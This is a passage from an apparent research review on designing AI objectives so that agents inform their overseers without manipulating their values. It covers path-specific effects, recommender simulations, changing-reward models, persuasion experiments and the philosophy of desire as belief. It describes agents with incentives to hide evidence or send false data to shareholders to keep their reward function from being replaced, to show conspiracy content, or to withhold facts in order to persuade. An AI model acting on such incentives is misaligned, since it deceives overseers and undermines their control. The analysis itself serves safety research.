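The recanting-twin method, which Iván Díaz introduced in 2023, divides the whole effect of an action among its paths. The twin of a recanting witness is a random draw from that variable's distribution among people with the same background characteristics. The calculation uses the person's own value of the variable for one path and the twin's for the other. In the shareholders' case, this credits 0.08 to the path from belief directly to approval and 0.12 to the path through values, which add up to the real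 gain of 0.2. The original path-specific effect of belief alone lies between −0.4 and 0, so the agent gets credit for its report under the recanting-twin method but not under the original one.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, examine how often the two kinds of effect disagree. They prove that the effects are equal when the outcome is linear and contains no product of the witness and the later variable, as with the additive score. The effects are also equal in a fully linear model where the action shifts the witness by the same amount in everyone with the same background. Degrees of confidence cannot always shift by the same amount, because a shareholder who is already 90 per cent sure cannot become 60 points surer.

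Le and colleagues simulated other cases, using 320 combinations of parameters in each scenario. In one scenario, the witness and the outcome are yes-or-no, as in the shareholders' example, but the later variable is graded. There the two methods gave opposite signs for the direct path from the witness to the outcome in 24.1 per cent of combinations, although the gaps were mostly below 0.05. Across the four scenarios with a graded later variable, the methods ranked the paths differently in 37.5 to 59.7 per cent of combinations. The parameters do not come from any real application, so these percentages do not show how often the methods would disagree about actual overseers.

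Disagreement became more common as the correlation between the witness's two potential values became more negative, and no experiment reveals this correlation. The method produces a remainder, the part of the total effect that it cannot assign to a path. A nonzero remainder indicates a recanting witness, but Le and colleagues found that the remainder's size did not predict disagreement. In the shareholders' case the remainder is exactly 0, even though the disagreement could hardly be more serious.

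### Redrawing the graph

The designers might instead divide the agent's action into components. For example, a report with photographs contains evidence and pictures, and an experimenter can send either one alone. This separates the effect of the pictures on values from the effect of the evidence on belief, using only feasible interventions. It cannot separate A → B → R from A → B → W → R, since both begin with the evidence. Gong and Zhu note the same limit in an earlier theory that defines effects by interventions. Its results match the path-specific ones only when there is no recanting witness.

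Dividing the belief into two variables is more promising. Perhaps the shareholders' estimate of how many people fall ill determines how useful they think the filters are, while their belief that the victims include their own employees' children makes them care. With a variable for each, the allowed path passes through the estimate and the blocked path through the belief about the children, so neither is a recanting witness. Steen and Vansteelandt call a variable like the belief about the children a mediating instrument. It must carry the report's whole effect on values and affect approval only through those values. If a high enough estimate itself makes the shareholders care, the estimate lies on both paths and is a recanting witness.

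Omitting a variable from the graph only hides the problem. Gong and Zhu find it odd that adding a variable can make an effect impossible to compute, since more information ought to help. If the designers omitted B and drew only A → W → R and A → R, the graph would contain no recanting witness, and the standard formula would give reporting a definite score of 0.4. But B is a common cause of W and R, so omitting it breaks the condition on which the formula depends, and the true score may still be anything from 0 to 0.4.

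So far the designers have been able to observe what shareholders believe, but Wu and colleagues deal with a recanting witness that nobody can measure. They apply their method to American data on whether an academic track at high school raises later wages by raising test scores. The track may also change traits such as self-discipline, which may affect both scores and wages. Wu and colleagues replace these traits with two sets of proxies. One set covers lateness, absences and homework time, and the other covers suspensions, fights and arrests. They estimate only the effect that runs from the track through test scores to wages without passing through the traits. In simulations with 1,000 observations, their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value about 92 to 93 per cent of the time. When they treated the proxies as the missing trait itself, the figure fell to between 21 and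 34 per cent.

The method needs proxies that vary enough to reflect the hidden variable, and it needs a cross-world independence assumption. For the shareholders, it would estimate the effect that the photographs have on approval through values, without passing through beliefs. The designers could subtract this from the total effect to get the effect that passes through beliefs, but that remainder includes any changes in values that beliefs cause, and the method cannot divide it further.

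The designers could credit the agent for every change in values that comes through beliefs. The agent would then lose credit only for changes in value that reach W directly, and the designers could measure its score by sending the evidence without the photographs. Reporting would score 0.6 in the worked example, so the agent would again have a reason to inform people. But it would also regain a control incentive on the shareholders' values, because it could raise its score by choosing facts that make them care. If the designers instead blocked every effect that passes through belief, the calculation would be just as easy, but the agent would earn nothing by informing anyone. Experiments can measure either version, but the proposal requires something in between.

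### When values shape later beliefs

People's values also affect their beliefs. Shareholders who care about pollution read more about it, and they may judge the evidence differently from those who don't. Since a causal influence diagram has no cycles, designers have to spread this mutual influence over time, so that this year's values affect next year's beliefs, which affect the values of the year after. The repeated-action graph of Farquhar and colleagues has arrows in both directions between the delicate and robust states at successive steps. Their objective keeps the arrows that lead out of the delicate state.

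Suppose the film from the earlier example raises the share of shareholders who care from 0.4 to 0.7. A year later, independent scientists publish a sound study of the factory. Shareholders who care read it and believe its findings with probability 0.9, and the others believe them with probability 0.3. With the film, 72 per cent of shareholders believe in the harm, and without it 54 per cent would have. The additional 18 per cent hold a true belief on good evidence, but the agent gets no credit for this because the film produced it by changing what people cared about.

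The designers can compute that score because the film works only through values, and they block that whole effect. A report that contains evidence is harder to handle. Shareholders remember the evidence, so what they believe this year affects what they believe next year, along a path that the designers allow. If this year's belief also affects what they care about next year, it becomes a recanting witness, a variable that lies on both an allowed path and a blocked one, even though no belief changes any value within a single year. This is why Farquhar and colleagues say that experiments cannot supply their score beyond one step.

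The imagined shareholder becomes less like a real person each year. By the third year, the designers need to know how someone would judge new evidence if they had known about the harm for two years but still cared only as much as a person who had never heard of it. Answers recorded before the first report help little with this. The designers could avoid the question and keep the calculation to one step by scoring each report only on the approval that soon follows. But the score would miss the report's later effects, and it wouldn't help with shareholders who start to care as soon as they believe the report.

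## Toy models and simulations of agents that influence the people who score them

Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation to find out whether a path-specific objective changes what a trained system does to its users.

### A recommender and its users

The simulation comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, who built it in 2020 to study systems that change their own audience. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a probability of clicking on each article type, which represents its preferences, and a loyalty, which determines how often users of that type turn up. The recommender is a small neural network that takes the type of the arriving user as input and picks a type of article to show. A click earns the recommender one point and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in the types of article they see, whether or not they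 click.

A recommender can earn more by making its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as something the recommender could fairly influence, since a service may win loyal users simply by being good.

Each network learns through small adjustments after every batch of recommendations, and every ten steps the program replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. This copying favours influence, because a network whose users have become predictable scores higher and is more likely to be copied. Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to this step by calculating the copying score as if users had their baseline preferences. They tried all three kinds of baseline. They used random recommendations as the default policy, and for the state baseline they used a rule that made each user's favourite type of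 article slightly more attractive at every step.

Farquhar and colleagues ran 2,000 training steps with 100 random seeds. With any of the three baselines, users' preferences ended closer to where they started than under ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations were about as accurate as under ordinary training, and loyalty changed just as fast, as intended. They plot the reduction in drift but do not state its size.

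The drift slowed but did not stop, because users grow fonder of whatever they see. Even random recommendations cause some drift, and accurate ones cause more, since they keep showing users things they already like. The simulation's original designers had proposed moving recommender networks between groups of users, so that a network would not be rewarded by users whose preferences it had changed. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this, preferences drifted less at first, because the networks learned more slowly. Later the networks became more accurate and the drift increased.

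This simulation is evidence that designers can weaken one route of influence in training and leave another working. It does not test whether beliefs can be separated from values, because the simulated users have no beliefs. Their loyalty stands in for the overseers' beliefs in the proposal, but it is only a tendency to come back.

### One variable for the whole mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take the opposite approach and use a single variable for everything that affects how a person evaluates the agent, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call this variable the person's "cognitive state", written θ. Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts and collects a reward at each step. The reward function depends on θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as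 well as the outside world. In each cognitive state, the person also has an opinion about what the agent should do when they are in another, much as a sober person can object in advance to what they would ask for when drunk.

Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call a change of belief a change in someone's reward function, and they consider it important to model beliefs separately. They give two reasons for not doing so. The first is practical. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from that person's feedback today, and existing methods mix preferences with beliefs, moods and mistakes. Such a method may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Removing the mistakes would require an accurate model of how people's errors shape their feedback, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply one. The second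 reason is that even with a separate belief variable, someone would still have to make the moral decision that the agent may not benefit from making people's beliefs worse.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man called Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100. Suppose the system's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives in his state at each step. The first showing subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100, so the total is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. Carroll and colleagues show that over any period longer than two steps, the system maximizes this score by showing him the theories at every step.

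The model's numbers are the same whether Bob's beliefs or his values changed, although the proposal would treat the two cases differently. If he now believes the theories, his wish to see more of them may be a derived preference, and a rule against false statements would have protected him. If he has come to enjoy outrage for its own sake, a value has changed.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will want the trainer to nudge her every time. Many people would approve of the nudge but disapprove of what happened to Bob, so no rule that uses only the numbers can give the answer they want in both cases. A separate variable for beliefs would help in Bob's case if he has learned something false, but not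 in Diana's, because she has learned nothing.

### Eight choices of judge

If people change, designers have to decide which version of a person should judge each action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Who judges the agent's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards influence that makes people easier to satisfy |
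| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards influence even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in their starting views, or change them as a side effect |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the agent | Gives no credit for improving on that development, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent may not alter their development | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |
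| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and the agent can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the agent did nothing | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |

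An agent scored by initial reward leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps feeding him theories and draws him back if he loses interest. Measuring his preferences again won't help, because he will ask for more theories. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. A robot scored by its partner's original dislike of carrying onions would stop the partner from ever picking one up.

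They place path-specific objectives under natural shifts reward, and their most relevant counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and rate it at −10 per step. Without the assistant's influence he would still want to be a poet, so an assistant scored by those preferences pushes him into poetry. The assistant is not rewarded for changing what he wants, but it is rewarded for a career that has this effect, which in Carey's terms is an impact incentive.

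Changing how far ahead the agent plans does not solve the problem either. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead cannot carry out slow manipulation, but it may choose clickbait, which gets attention immediately and reduces trust later. An agent that plans further ahead can account for that loss of trust, but slow manipulation also becomes worthwhile for it.

Carroll and colleagues use small examples and chose the numbers themselves. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often would. They also assume that the designers know every version of the person and how the agent's actions lead from one to another. The difficulty of choosing a judge in these examples therefore does not come from ignorance about the person, although real designers would know much less.

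### Fixes for reward tampering when overseers can change

The methods against reward tampering described earlier assume that people want the same thing throughout, and that only the agent's record of it can be corrupted. If instead the shareholders' wishes depend on what they learn, and the agent's reward function follows those wishes, a causal influence diagram needs an arrow from the agent's action to the shareholders' views and another from those views to the reward function. In that case, some of the methods give the agent a reason to manipulate people.

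One method has the agent judge all future states by its current reward function. If that function counts only profit, and the agent plans for the possibility that shareholders will replace the function, then the agent gains by preventing the replacement. Shareholders who learn about the factory's emissions will want a cleaner factory, so the agent has an incentive to hide the evidence or send them false data. Its action changes their views, which determine its next reward function and therefore its later actions and the profit they produce. If the agent instead plans as though its reward function will never change, it ignores this chain of effects and has no incentive to deceive the shareholders. However, it may behave erratically when the function does change, because it has not planned for this.

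Other agents keep no reward function of their own and treat everything people do as evidence of what they want. This works well while people's wishes are fixed, since the agent has no stored function to tamper with. But if the agent's actions can change those wishes, which directly determine its score, it gains by making people want something easier to provide.

The counterfactual reward still removes the incentive, but designers need a model of how people's views change and must know in advance which questions a safe default policy would ask. A path-specific objective requires designers to separate the views the agent is allowed to influence from those it isn't, and people's beliefs may be too closely connected for that.

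Another option is to train a new agent from scratch after each round of feedback, so that nobody scores an agent that has already influenced them. This rules out continuous conversation between the agent and its overseers during training. It also doesn't prevent influence within a single answer. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human ratings to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or an air of authority may already have influenced them. The next agent then learns from those ratings.

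All these conclusions come from tracing arrows through diagrams, and no experiment supports them. The diagrams also combine the overseers' beliefs and everything they want into one variable, so a diagram that shows no incentive to manipulate people's views also shows no incentive to inform them.

### Simulations that separate beliefs from values

The persuasion game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the proposal's model among the simulations published in 2025 and 2026. A persuader talks to a target who has to choose among three policies. The game has separate variables for what the target knows about the policies and how much the target values their effects. In the first experiment, the target is a bot whose values never change. It changes its choice only when new information shows that a different policy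 suits those values better.

Moore and colleagues set up every game so that the bot prefers one policy at the start, would prefer a second if it knew everything, and would prefer a third, the persuader's, if it learned two particular facts. To win, the persuader has to reveal those facts and withhold others. As the persuader, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did very well when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to find them out by asking.

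A path-specific objective would not discourage this. The bot's values stay the same, so the persuader's whole effect passes through the bot's beliefs and counts fully toward its score, even when the bot ends up with a policy it would have rejected had it known everything. To compute such a score, designers also need an estimate of their overseers' values. If the agent can see or learn that estimate, it has part of the information that o3 needed to win.

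Other work labels beliefs and desires separately but uses the terms differently. *PersuasiveToM* (2025) tests whether language models can track a person's beliefs and desires through a persuasive conversation. In one example, Alice's desire to go shopping turns into a willingness to compromise. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that classes the other person as unwilling, uncertain or willing, then infers the belief behind that attitude. Willingness to agree to a request is a derived preference, so neither paper models a change in what someone values for its own sake.

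The proposal models both an overseer's beliefs and their values, but most of the other simulations include only one of the two. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a chatbot picks whatever response most strengthens the belief its user has just expressed. The simulated user has beliefs but no preferences. It updates perfectly on the evidence, yet it can still become confident of something false because it does not suspect the chatbot. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader by rewarding it for shifts in a simulated person's beliefs, which are measured from the probabilities inside the language model playing that person. Developers can therefore already reward an agent for moving a belief variable, at least when the person is simulated.

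*SimUSER* (2025) covers preferences instead. Fifty simulated users, played by a language model, saw only action and horror films and then rated 500 films. They tended to rate those two genres higher as they scrolled, especially after more than 20 pages, while their ratings of most other genres fell. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a framework that divides preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, but does not simulate it.

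Language models are also doubtful stand-ins for people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and let them talk. By its stricter measure, only 1.9 per cent of those played by GPT-4o drifted from their initial values, and 6.4 per cent of those played by a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B. But the simulated population did not match the survey, in which many people hold moderate views. A researcher who looked only at drift would have thought the simulation accurate. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), which tracks how beliefs spread among language models, has not checked its results against data on human persuasion.

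None of these simulations lets an agent change both beliefs and basic values while also letting the beliefs affect the values. One that did would be easy to write, and a short calculation gives its result. Suppose that a share λ of the shareholders care about the harm exactly when they believe in it, and that each of the others cares with probability 0.4 whatever they believe. Suppose also that the report raises belief from 0.4 to 0.6, as before, and dissuades nobody. The real gain in approval from reporting is then 0.08 + 0.12λ, but the path-specific gain is 0.08 × (1 − λ).

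| Share whose values follow their beliefs (λ) | Real gain from reporting | Gain the agent gets credit for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

When beliefs shape values more strongly, an honest report gets more approval, but the agent receives less credit for it. A simulation with thousands of shareholders would give the same result, but the designers could not use it to find out which row describes their own shareholders, because the programmer has to choose λ before running it.

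## Philosophical arguments on whether beliefs and desires are separate

Philosophers ask whether having a certain belief can ever require having a certain desire. If it can, anyone who has the belief without the desire has made a mistake, and the path-specific score may depend on how that person would vote.

### The Humean view and its opponents

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), the philosopher David Lewis takes "passions" to mean desires, including calm ones, and reads Hume as holding that people do what they believe will serve their desires. On this reading, someone with no desires would never be more inclined to do one thing than another, whatever they believed.

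Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, connect the view that beliefs and desires are separate with Hume's wider doubts about necessary connections between distinct things. On this view, no belief requires a desire, even in someone perfectly rational, and no desire requires a belief. A shareholder could learn everything about the smoke and its victims and still not want to stop it, without reasoning badly.

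Opponents of this view think that judging something good brings a desire for it. Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), gives them an example. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, a voter's old friend who is sensible and cooperative, and Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. The voter chooses Meane, believing that this would be good, all things considered. The voter seems to have acted on a belief about what is good, against their own desires.

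Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. The voter wants to hire the best candidate, but without the enthusiasm they feel about having Neiss as a colleague. A Humean can give this reply in any such case, since some cold desire would always explain the action, and this makes the Humean view hard to refute or test.

The same move changes how one classifies the shareholders' preferences. Suppose the report convinces a shareholder that the company is wronging its neighbours, and the shareholder starts to object to pollution. An anti-Humean can say that the new belief produced a new basic preference. A Humean can say that the shareholder always had a cold desire not to wrong anyone and has now learned what that involves, so the objection to pollution is a derived preference. On the Humean's account, the designers' variable W was already partly a belief.

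Anti-Humeans usually claim only that rational people want what they judge to be good. Other people may not want it, and in a passage that Putnam (2004) quotes in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson lists boredom, apathy and despair among the possible causes. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that many Humeans could accept the claim about rational people. The philosopher Michael Smith, for example, defends the Humean theory of motivation but allows that reason may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, as long as the two are different states. Hájek and Pettit's Humean denies that reason can require this.

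### The argument against desire as belief

Lewis turned one version of the anti-Humean claim into an equation and tried to show that no rational person could satisfy it. The equation states that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good:

$$V(A) = C(A \text{ is good})$$

Here A is any statement, such as "the factory fits filters". C is the person's confidence that a statement is true, and V is how much they want it to be true, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For simplicity, A is either good or not good, with nothing in between.

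Consider a shareholder who does not know whether the factory will fit filters or whether fitting them would be good, and who finds all four combinations equally likely:

| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Factory fits filters, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Factory fits filters, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Factory does not fit filters, but doing so would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
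| Factory does not fit filters, and doing so would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before any news arrives, the equation holds. The shareholder's confidence that filters would be good is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. In decision theory, the desirability of the filters is the average value of the possibilities in which the factory fits them, weighted by how likely each would be if it did. If the first row counts as 1 and the second as 0, that average is also 1/2.

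Now an adviser who knows the answer to both questions tells the shareholder only that at least one answer is yes. This rules out the last row, so Bayesian conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, sets its probability to 0 and scales up the others in proportion. The shareholder's confidence that filters would be good rises to 2/3, and the equation requires the filters' desirability to be 2/3 as well. But in decision theory their desirability is the average over the first two rows, which is still 1/2 because those rows are still equally likely.

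The gap can be much larger. If the shareholder had started with independent probabilities of 0.1 for each yes, the same news would have raised confidence that the filters were good to 0.53 but left their desirability at 0.1. So, as Hájek and Pettit note, it does not help to claim only that desire and belief are nearly equal.

Lewis's own proof takes a slightly longer route, which Bradley and List (2009) restate in *Desire-as-belief revisited*:

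1. The equation holds both before and after someone learns that A is true.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. This is the invariance requirement.
3. Therefore, learning that A is true cannot change the person's confidence that A is good.

The shareholder satisfies the conclusion before the adviser speaks but not afterwards. The shareholder is then 2/3 confident that filters would be good, but this would fall to 1/2 on learning that the factory was fitting them. Only trivial cases escape the argument, such as those in which one of the four possibilities starts with zero probability. Lewis rejected the equation because the alternative was to give up Bayesian learning.

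The invariance requirement assumes that each complete possibility keeps the same value whatever the evidence. Lewis's reason, which Bradley and Stefánsson quote, is that a complete possibility already specifies what is good in it. For example, Lewis assigns a high value to the possibility that pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly for ever, because the suffering is good in that possibility. He also gives it almost no credence. If he changed his mind about whether pain is good, his credence in the possibility would change, but the value he assigns to it would not.

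### Replies to the argument

The equation compares two unlike things. Its left side depends only on the possibilities in which A is true, and its right side on all of them. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, puts the same restriction on both sides. A rational person desires A to the degree that they expect the world to be good if A is true:

$$V(A) = \sum_i i \times C(\text{the world is good to degree } i \mid A)$$

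In the shareholder's case, both sides of the formula stay at 1/2 when the adviser speaks. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this formula. Humeans say that people's desires determine how good a world is, and anti-Humeans deny it. The argument does not refute the formula, because the formula leaves this original dispute open.

Broome's version also allows for degrees of goodness, which the simple equation leaves out. This omission causes problems even when no new evidence arrives. In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat, and someone is 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be. According to the simple equation, saving both is only slightly more than 5 per cent more desirable than saving Ann alone, yet most people would go to great trouble to rescue Bob as well. Confidence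 that something is good does not measure how much good it does, so the simple equation cannot represent a weight such as W in the shareholders' model.

Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, objects that the revised formula connects desire to beliefs about how good complete outcomes are, whereas anti-Humeans will also want to explain how someone is moved by the belief that giving this money to charity is good. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

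Hájek and Pettit keep the simple equation but question whether "A is good" means the same thing before and after the news. Perhaps "filters are good" means roughly "I approve of filters", so its content depends on the speaker's state of mind. The adviser's news changes the shareholder's state of mind, so the phrase may then refer to a different set of possibilities, whose total probability is still 1/2. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, since one can nearly always find a statement whose probability matches a given desire.

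This view also makes moral disagreement puzzling. If one shareholder calls filters good and another calls them bad, both have correctly reported their attitudes and they don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat such a difference as a sign that somebody has gone wrong, so they still have something to argue about. They find this answer more convincing for "right" than for "good". If the right act is the one the agent expects to do the most good, two people who disagree about what is right may have different information, and each would want to hear the other's.

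The table treats the goodness of filters as a separate fact that holds in some rows and not in others. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that anyone who accepts the equation must reject this picture, and that the argument is therefore unsound. Let H be the statement that something good happens. It is trivially good that something good happens, so a rational person is certain that H is good and that its negation is not. By the equation, H has desirability 1 and its negation 0. The averaging rule of decision theory then makes the desirability of filters equal to the probability of H if the factory fits them. The equation also makes their desirability equal to the person's confidence that filters are good. That confidence must therefore equal the conditional probability that something good happens if the factory fits filters. Learning that the factory is fitting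 them cannot change this probability, because it is already conditional on that fact.

Campbell anticipates a reply based on Lewis's 1976 argument that no rule can supply, for every pair of statements, a third whose probability always equals the conditional probability of one given the other. If Lewis is right, the statement "filters are good" that Campbell's reading requires does not exist, and the equation fails for a different reason. Campbell responds that this would be a new argument and that the 1976 result is controversial. Both points are fair, but defenders of the equation would still have to answer the 1976 proof.

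Bradley and List attribute the problem to the adviser's statement, which mixes a fact about the factory with a claim about what is good. Unsurprisingly, it affects the shareholder's judgement of both. Bradley and List describe each possible world by two components, one for the facts and one for what is good, and assume that the person treats the two as independent. Learning a pure fact then never changes the person's beliefs about what is good. If the equation is restricted to factual statements whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter, it stays consistent with invariance however many facts the person learns.

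Bradley and List do not claim that people always keep beliefs and desires separate. They give the example of an athlete who sprints badly and jumps well, and who would like decathlon scoring to favour jumpers. On learning that they will in fact sprint well, the athlete may come to prefer scoring that favours sprinters. Bradley and List think one should give up invariance in such cases, since a person who finds a link between what is true and what is good can reasonably re-evaluate something on learning that it is true.

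Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance altogether. In the decision theory that Lewis used, a statement's desirability is commonly understood as how welcome it would be to learn that the statement is true. Someone almost certain to survive the day would not be excited to hear that they will, but would be devastated to hear that they won't. As a statement becomes certain, its desirability moves towards neutral. Bradley and Stefánsson explain that the numbers shift because the scale has its zero at what the person already takes for granted. The person's ranking of complete worlds can stay the same, so learning need not change their fundamental values.

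Another way to avoid the refutation is to measure desire differently. The left side of the equation measures how good things probably are if A is true, which makes A desirable when it is merely a good sign. If the factory fitted filters only when its emissions were especially dangerous, filters would be bad news even though they helped. Causal decision theory instead measures how good things would be if one brought A about. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that the equation can hold if desire is measured causally, because learning that A is true may then change how desirable A is. They add that anti-Humeans could reply that the refutation applies only to impossibly idealised people, or that decision theory cannot express their view at all.

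Williams shows that measuring desire causally does not always avoid the contradiction. For someone who already knows how everything depends causally on everything else, the two measures of desire agree, and the contradiction returns. A similar proof works against a version based on objective chances. One version avoids the contradiction by reading "A is good" as "if A were true, things would go well", but Williams thinks it gives terrible advice. In one example, a player flips a long run of coins, going to hell if every coin lands heads and winning two sweets otherwise. Anyone who declines to play gets one sweet. According to some theories of such conditionals, it is simply true that the coins would not all land heads. This version then gives hell no weight and recommends playing for the extra sweet.

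Like Bradley and List, Williams prefers to resist the argument by doubting that a person could coherently learn any given piece of evidence without also revising their views about what is good. The simple equation still looks doubtful after these replies, but they show that the argument does not refute every rational connection between judging something good and wanting it.

### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

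Everyone in that debate assumes that statements of fact are distinct from evaluations. Some ordinary words make this distinction hard to maintain. Calling a teacher cruel is a criticism, but a historian can also use "cruel" to report what a king was like. Bernard Williams (a different philosopher from the critic of causal decision theory) named such concepts "thick" in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he described them as both guided by the world and guiding action, unlike thin concepts such as "good" and "right".

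Putnam argues that nobody can divide "cruel" into a description and an attitude, because nobody can state the description without using the word or a synonym. The description cannot be "causing deep suffering", because surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but usually were not cruel, and a person who corrupts a gifted child to stop the child from fulfilling a talent is cruel even if the child never feels pain. The philosopher John McDowell supports this with a thought experiment about an outsider who cannot adopt a community's moral outlook, even in imagination. The outsider could not predict which new acts the community would call cruel, but should be able to if the word tracked a feature that one could describe neutrally.

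R. M. Hare, the best-known critic of this view, thought people could accept the description without accepting the evaluation. In an example Putnam discusses, a boy spits in a classmate's face and the classmate hits him. The teacher says the spitting was rude. "I will grant you that, it was rude," the classmate later tells the boy, with a grin. Hare concluded that people can agree an act is rude without thinking worse of it. Putnam replies that the classmate may have meant that rudeness is bad but sometimes deserved. He adds that the remark would have no point unless "rude" carried some criticism.

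A stronger objection is that McDowell's point about the outsider, even if correct, doesn't prove the two parts inseparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse "distributively just" as meaning that a distribution is good and has certain unspecified properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. On this analysis, an outsider who doesn't know which properties the community admires could not apply the phrase correctly, but its meaning still consists of an evaluation and a description that can be stated separately.

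Other critics think that speakers usually convey the evaluation but that it isn't part of the word's meaning. Most listeners would understand someone who complained that a carnival wasn't lewd and hoped it would be next year. Simon Blackburn adds that people need to separate a word's description from its evaluation in order to criticise the word. For instance, calling grown women "cute" expresses admiration for an infantile and unthreatening manner, and anyone who objects to this has to distinguish the manner from the admiration.

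Even if thick concepts cannot be divided, it does not follow that beliefs bring desires with them. Putnam concedes that someone may know that an act is cruel, or even evil, and still have no motive to refrain from it. Using the concept requires the ability to take up a moral point of view in imagination. So a shareholder could understand and accept that the company had been cruel without caring any more about its victims.

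### What the arrow from belief to value would stand for

An arrow in a causal diagram represents a causal effect, but Humeans and their opponents disagree about what reason requires. A Humean can agree that the report will make many shareholders care, through sympathy or habit, and will deny only that an unmoved shareholder is irrational. Humeanism therefore allows a causal arrow from belief (B) to basic preference (W), so it does not show that the unlinked graph is correct. It does give the path-specific score a possible case to describe, because if beliefs and values are distinct, a shareholder could have the new belief and the old value.

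Anti-Humeans hold that in every rational person, beliefs about what is good give rise to desires. Suppose a shareholder becomes convinced that the company ought to protect its neighbours, and so comes to want it to. To leave out the change in her values, the designers have to combine her new conviction with her old indifference, so they score the agent by the vote of someone whose attitudes conflict. Those who think that desires are themselves evaluations can take a less demanding view. Hazlett, in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, holds that a desire is accurate only if its object is good, but that it is not irrational to desire something one believes is not good. On this view, the shareholder could believe that the company ought to protect its neighbours and stay indifferent without being irrational.

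Whether a report of plain facts changes a shareholder's values, as the anti-Humean's arrow allows, depends on what the shareholder takes facts to be evidence of. Bradley and List think the most defensible form of the equation applies only to complete descriptions of the facts. If the shareholder also treats facts and values as independent, learning more facts can change their derived preferences, such as the preference for filters, but not their ranking of these complete descriptions. The unlinked graph describes this case, and even an anti-Humean could accept it under these conditions. Independence fails if the shareholder reads about a sick child and concludes that people owe their neighbours more than the shareholder had thought.

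If "filters are good" means "I approve of filters", a shareholder who believes that filters are good has a belief about their own attitude. Changing the attitude would ordinarily change the belief, so the arrow would have to run from W to B.

The arrow between B and W is ill-defined in two cases. Some anti-Humeans hold that a desire is just a belief about what is good, or about what one has reason to do. Whenever B is a belief of that kind, B and W would be the same state, so it would be impossible to change one while holding the other fixed. Thick concepts create a similar problem if their descriptive and evaluative parts really are inseparable. When a shareholder comes to believe that the company has treated sick families callously, the designers cannot include the whole belief in B without including an evaluation. They could restrict B to neutral facts, such as how many people fell ill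 and when managers found out. But then the agent would be rewarded for reporting the dates and not for helping shareholders see that the managers had been callous.

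## Whether behaviour reveals which part is belief and which is value

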